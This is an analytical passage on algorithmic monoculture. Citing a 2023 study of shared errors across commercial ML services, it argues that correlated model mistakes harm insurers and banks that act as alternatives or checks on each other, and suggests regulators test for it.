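In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial services that classify text, images and speech, and found that every service misclassified some of the same people. When one service improved, it mostly helped people whom another service already classified correctly. A firm that buys from different developers may therefore get less protection than it expects, especially since more accurate language models tend to share more of their errors.

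The harm from monoculture depends on how the firms are connected. If an insurer, a repair company and a bank handle the same claim in turn, shared failures spoil fewer claims than independent ones would, as in any series system. Monoculture is harmful when firms are alternatives or check one another. If one insurer wrongly rejects a customer, another that makes the same mistake will reject them too, and a bank's agent won't catch a false invoice that got past the insurer's copy of the same model.

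Shared errors are well documented, but the movement of most pipelines to one model is a forecast. Differences in price and in the cost of failure make that movement less likely, as would a split between cautious and bold models. An insurer acting alone has little reason to prevent it, because a steadier model lowers the insurer's own losses even if it makes an industry-wide failure more likely. The insurer's tests wouldn't reveal the danger either, because they measure how often its own agents fail, not which other firms fail at the same time. An insurance regulator could detect the danger by sending the same difficult claims to many insurers and comparing their mistakes.
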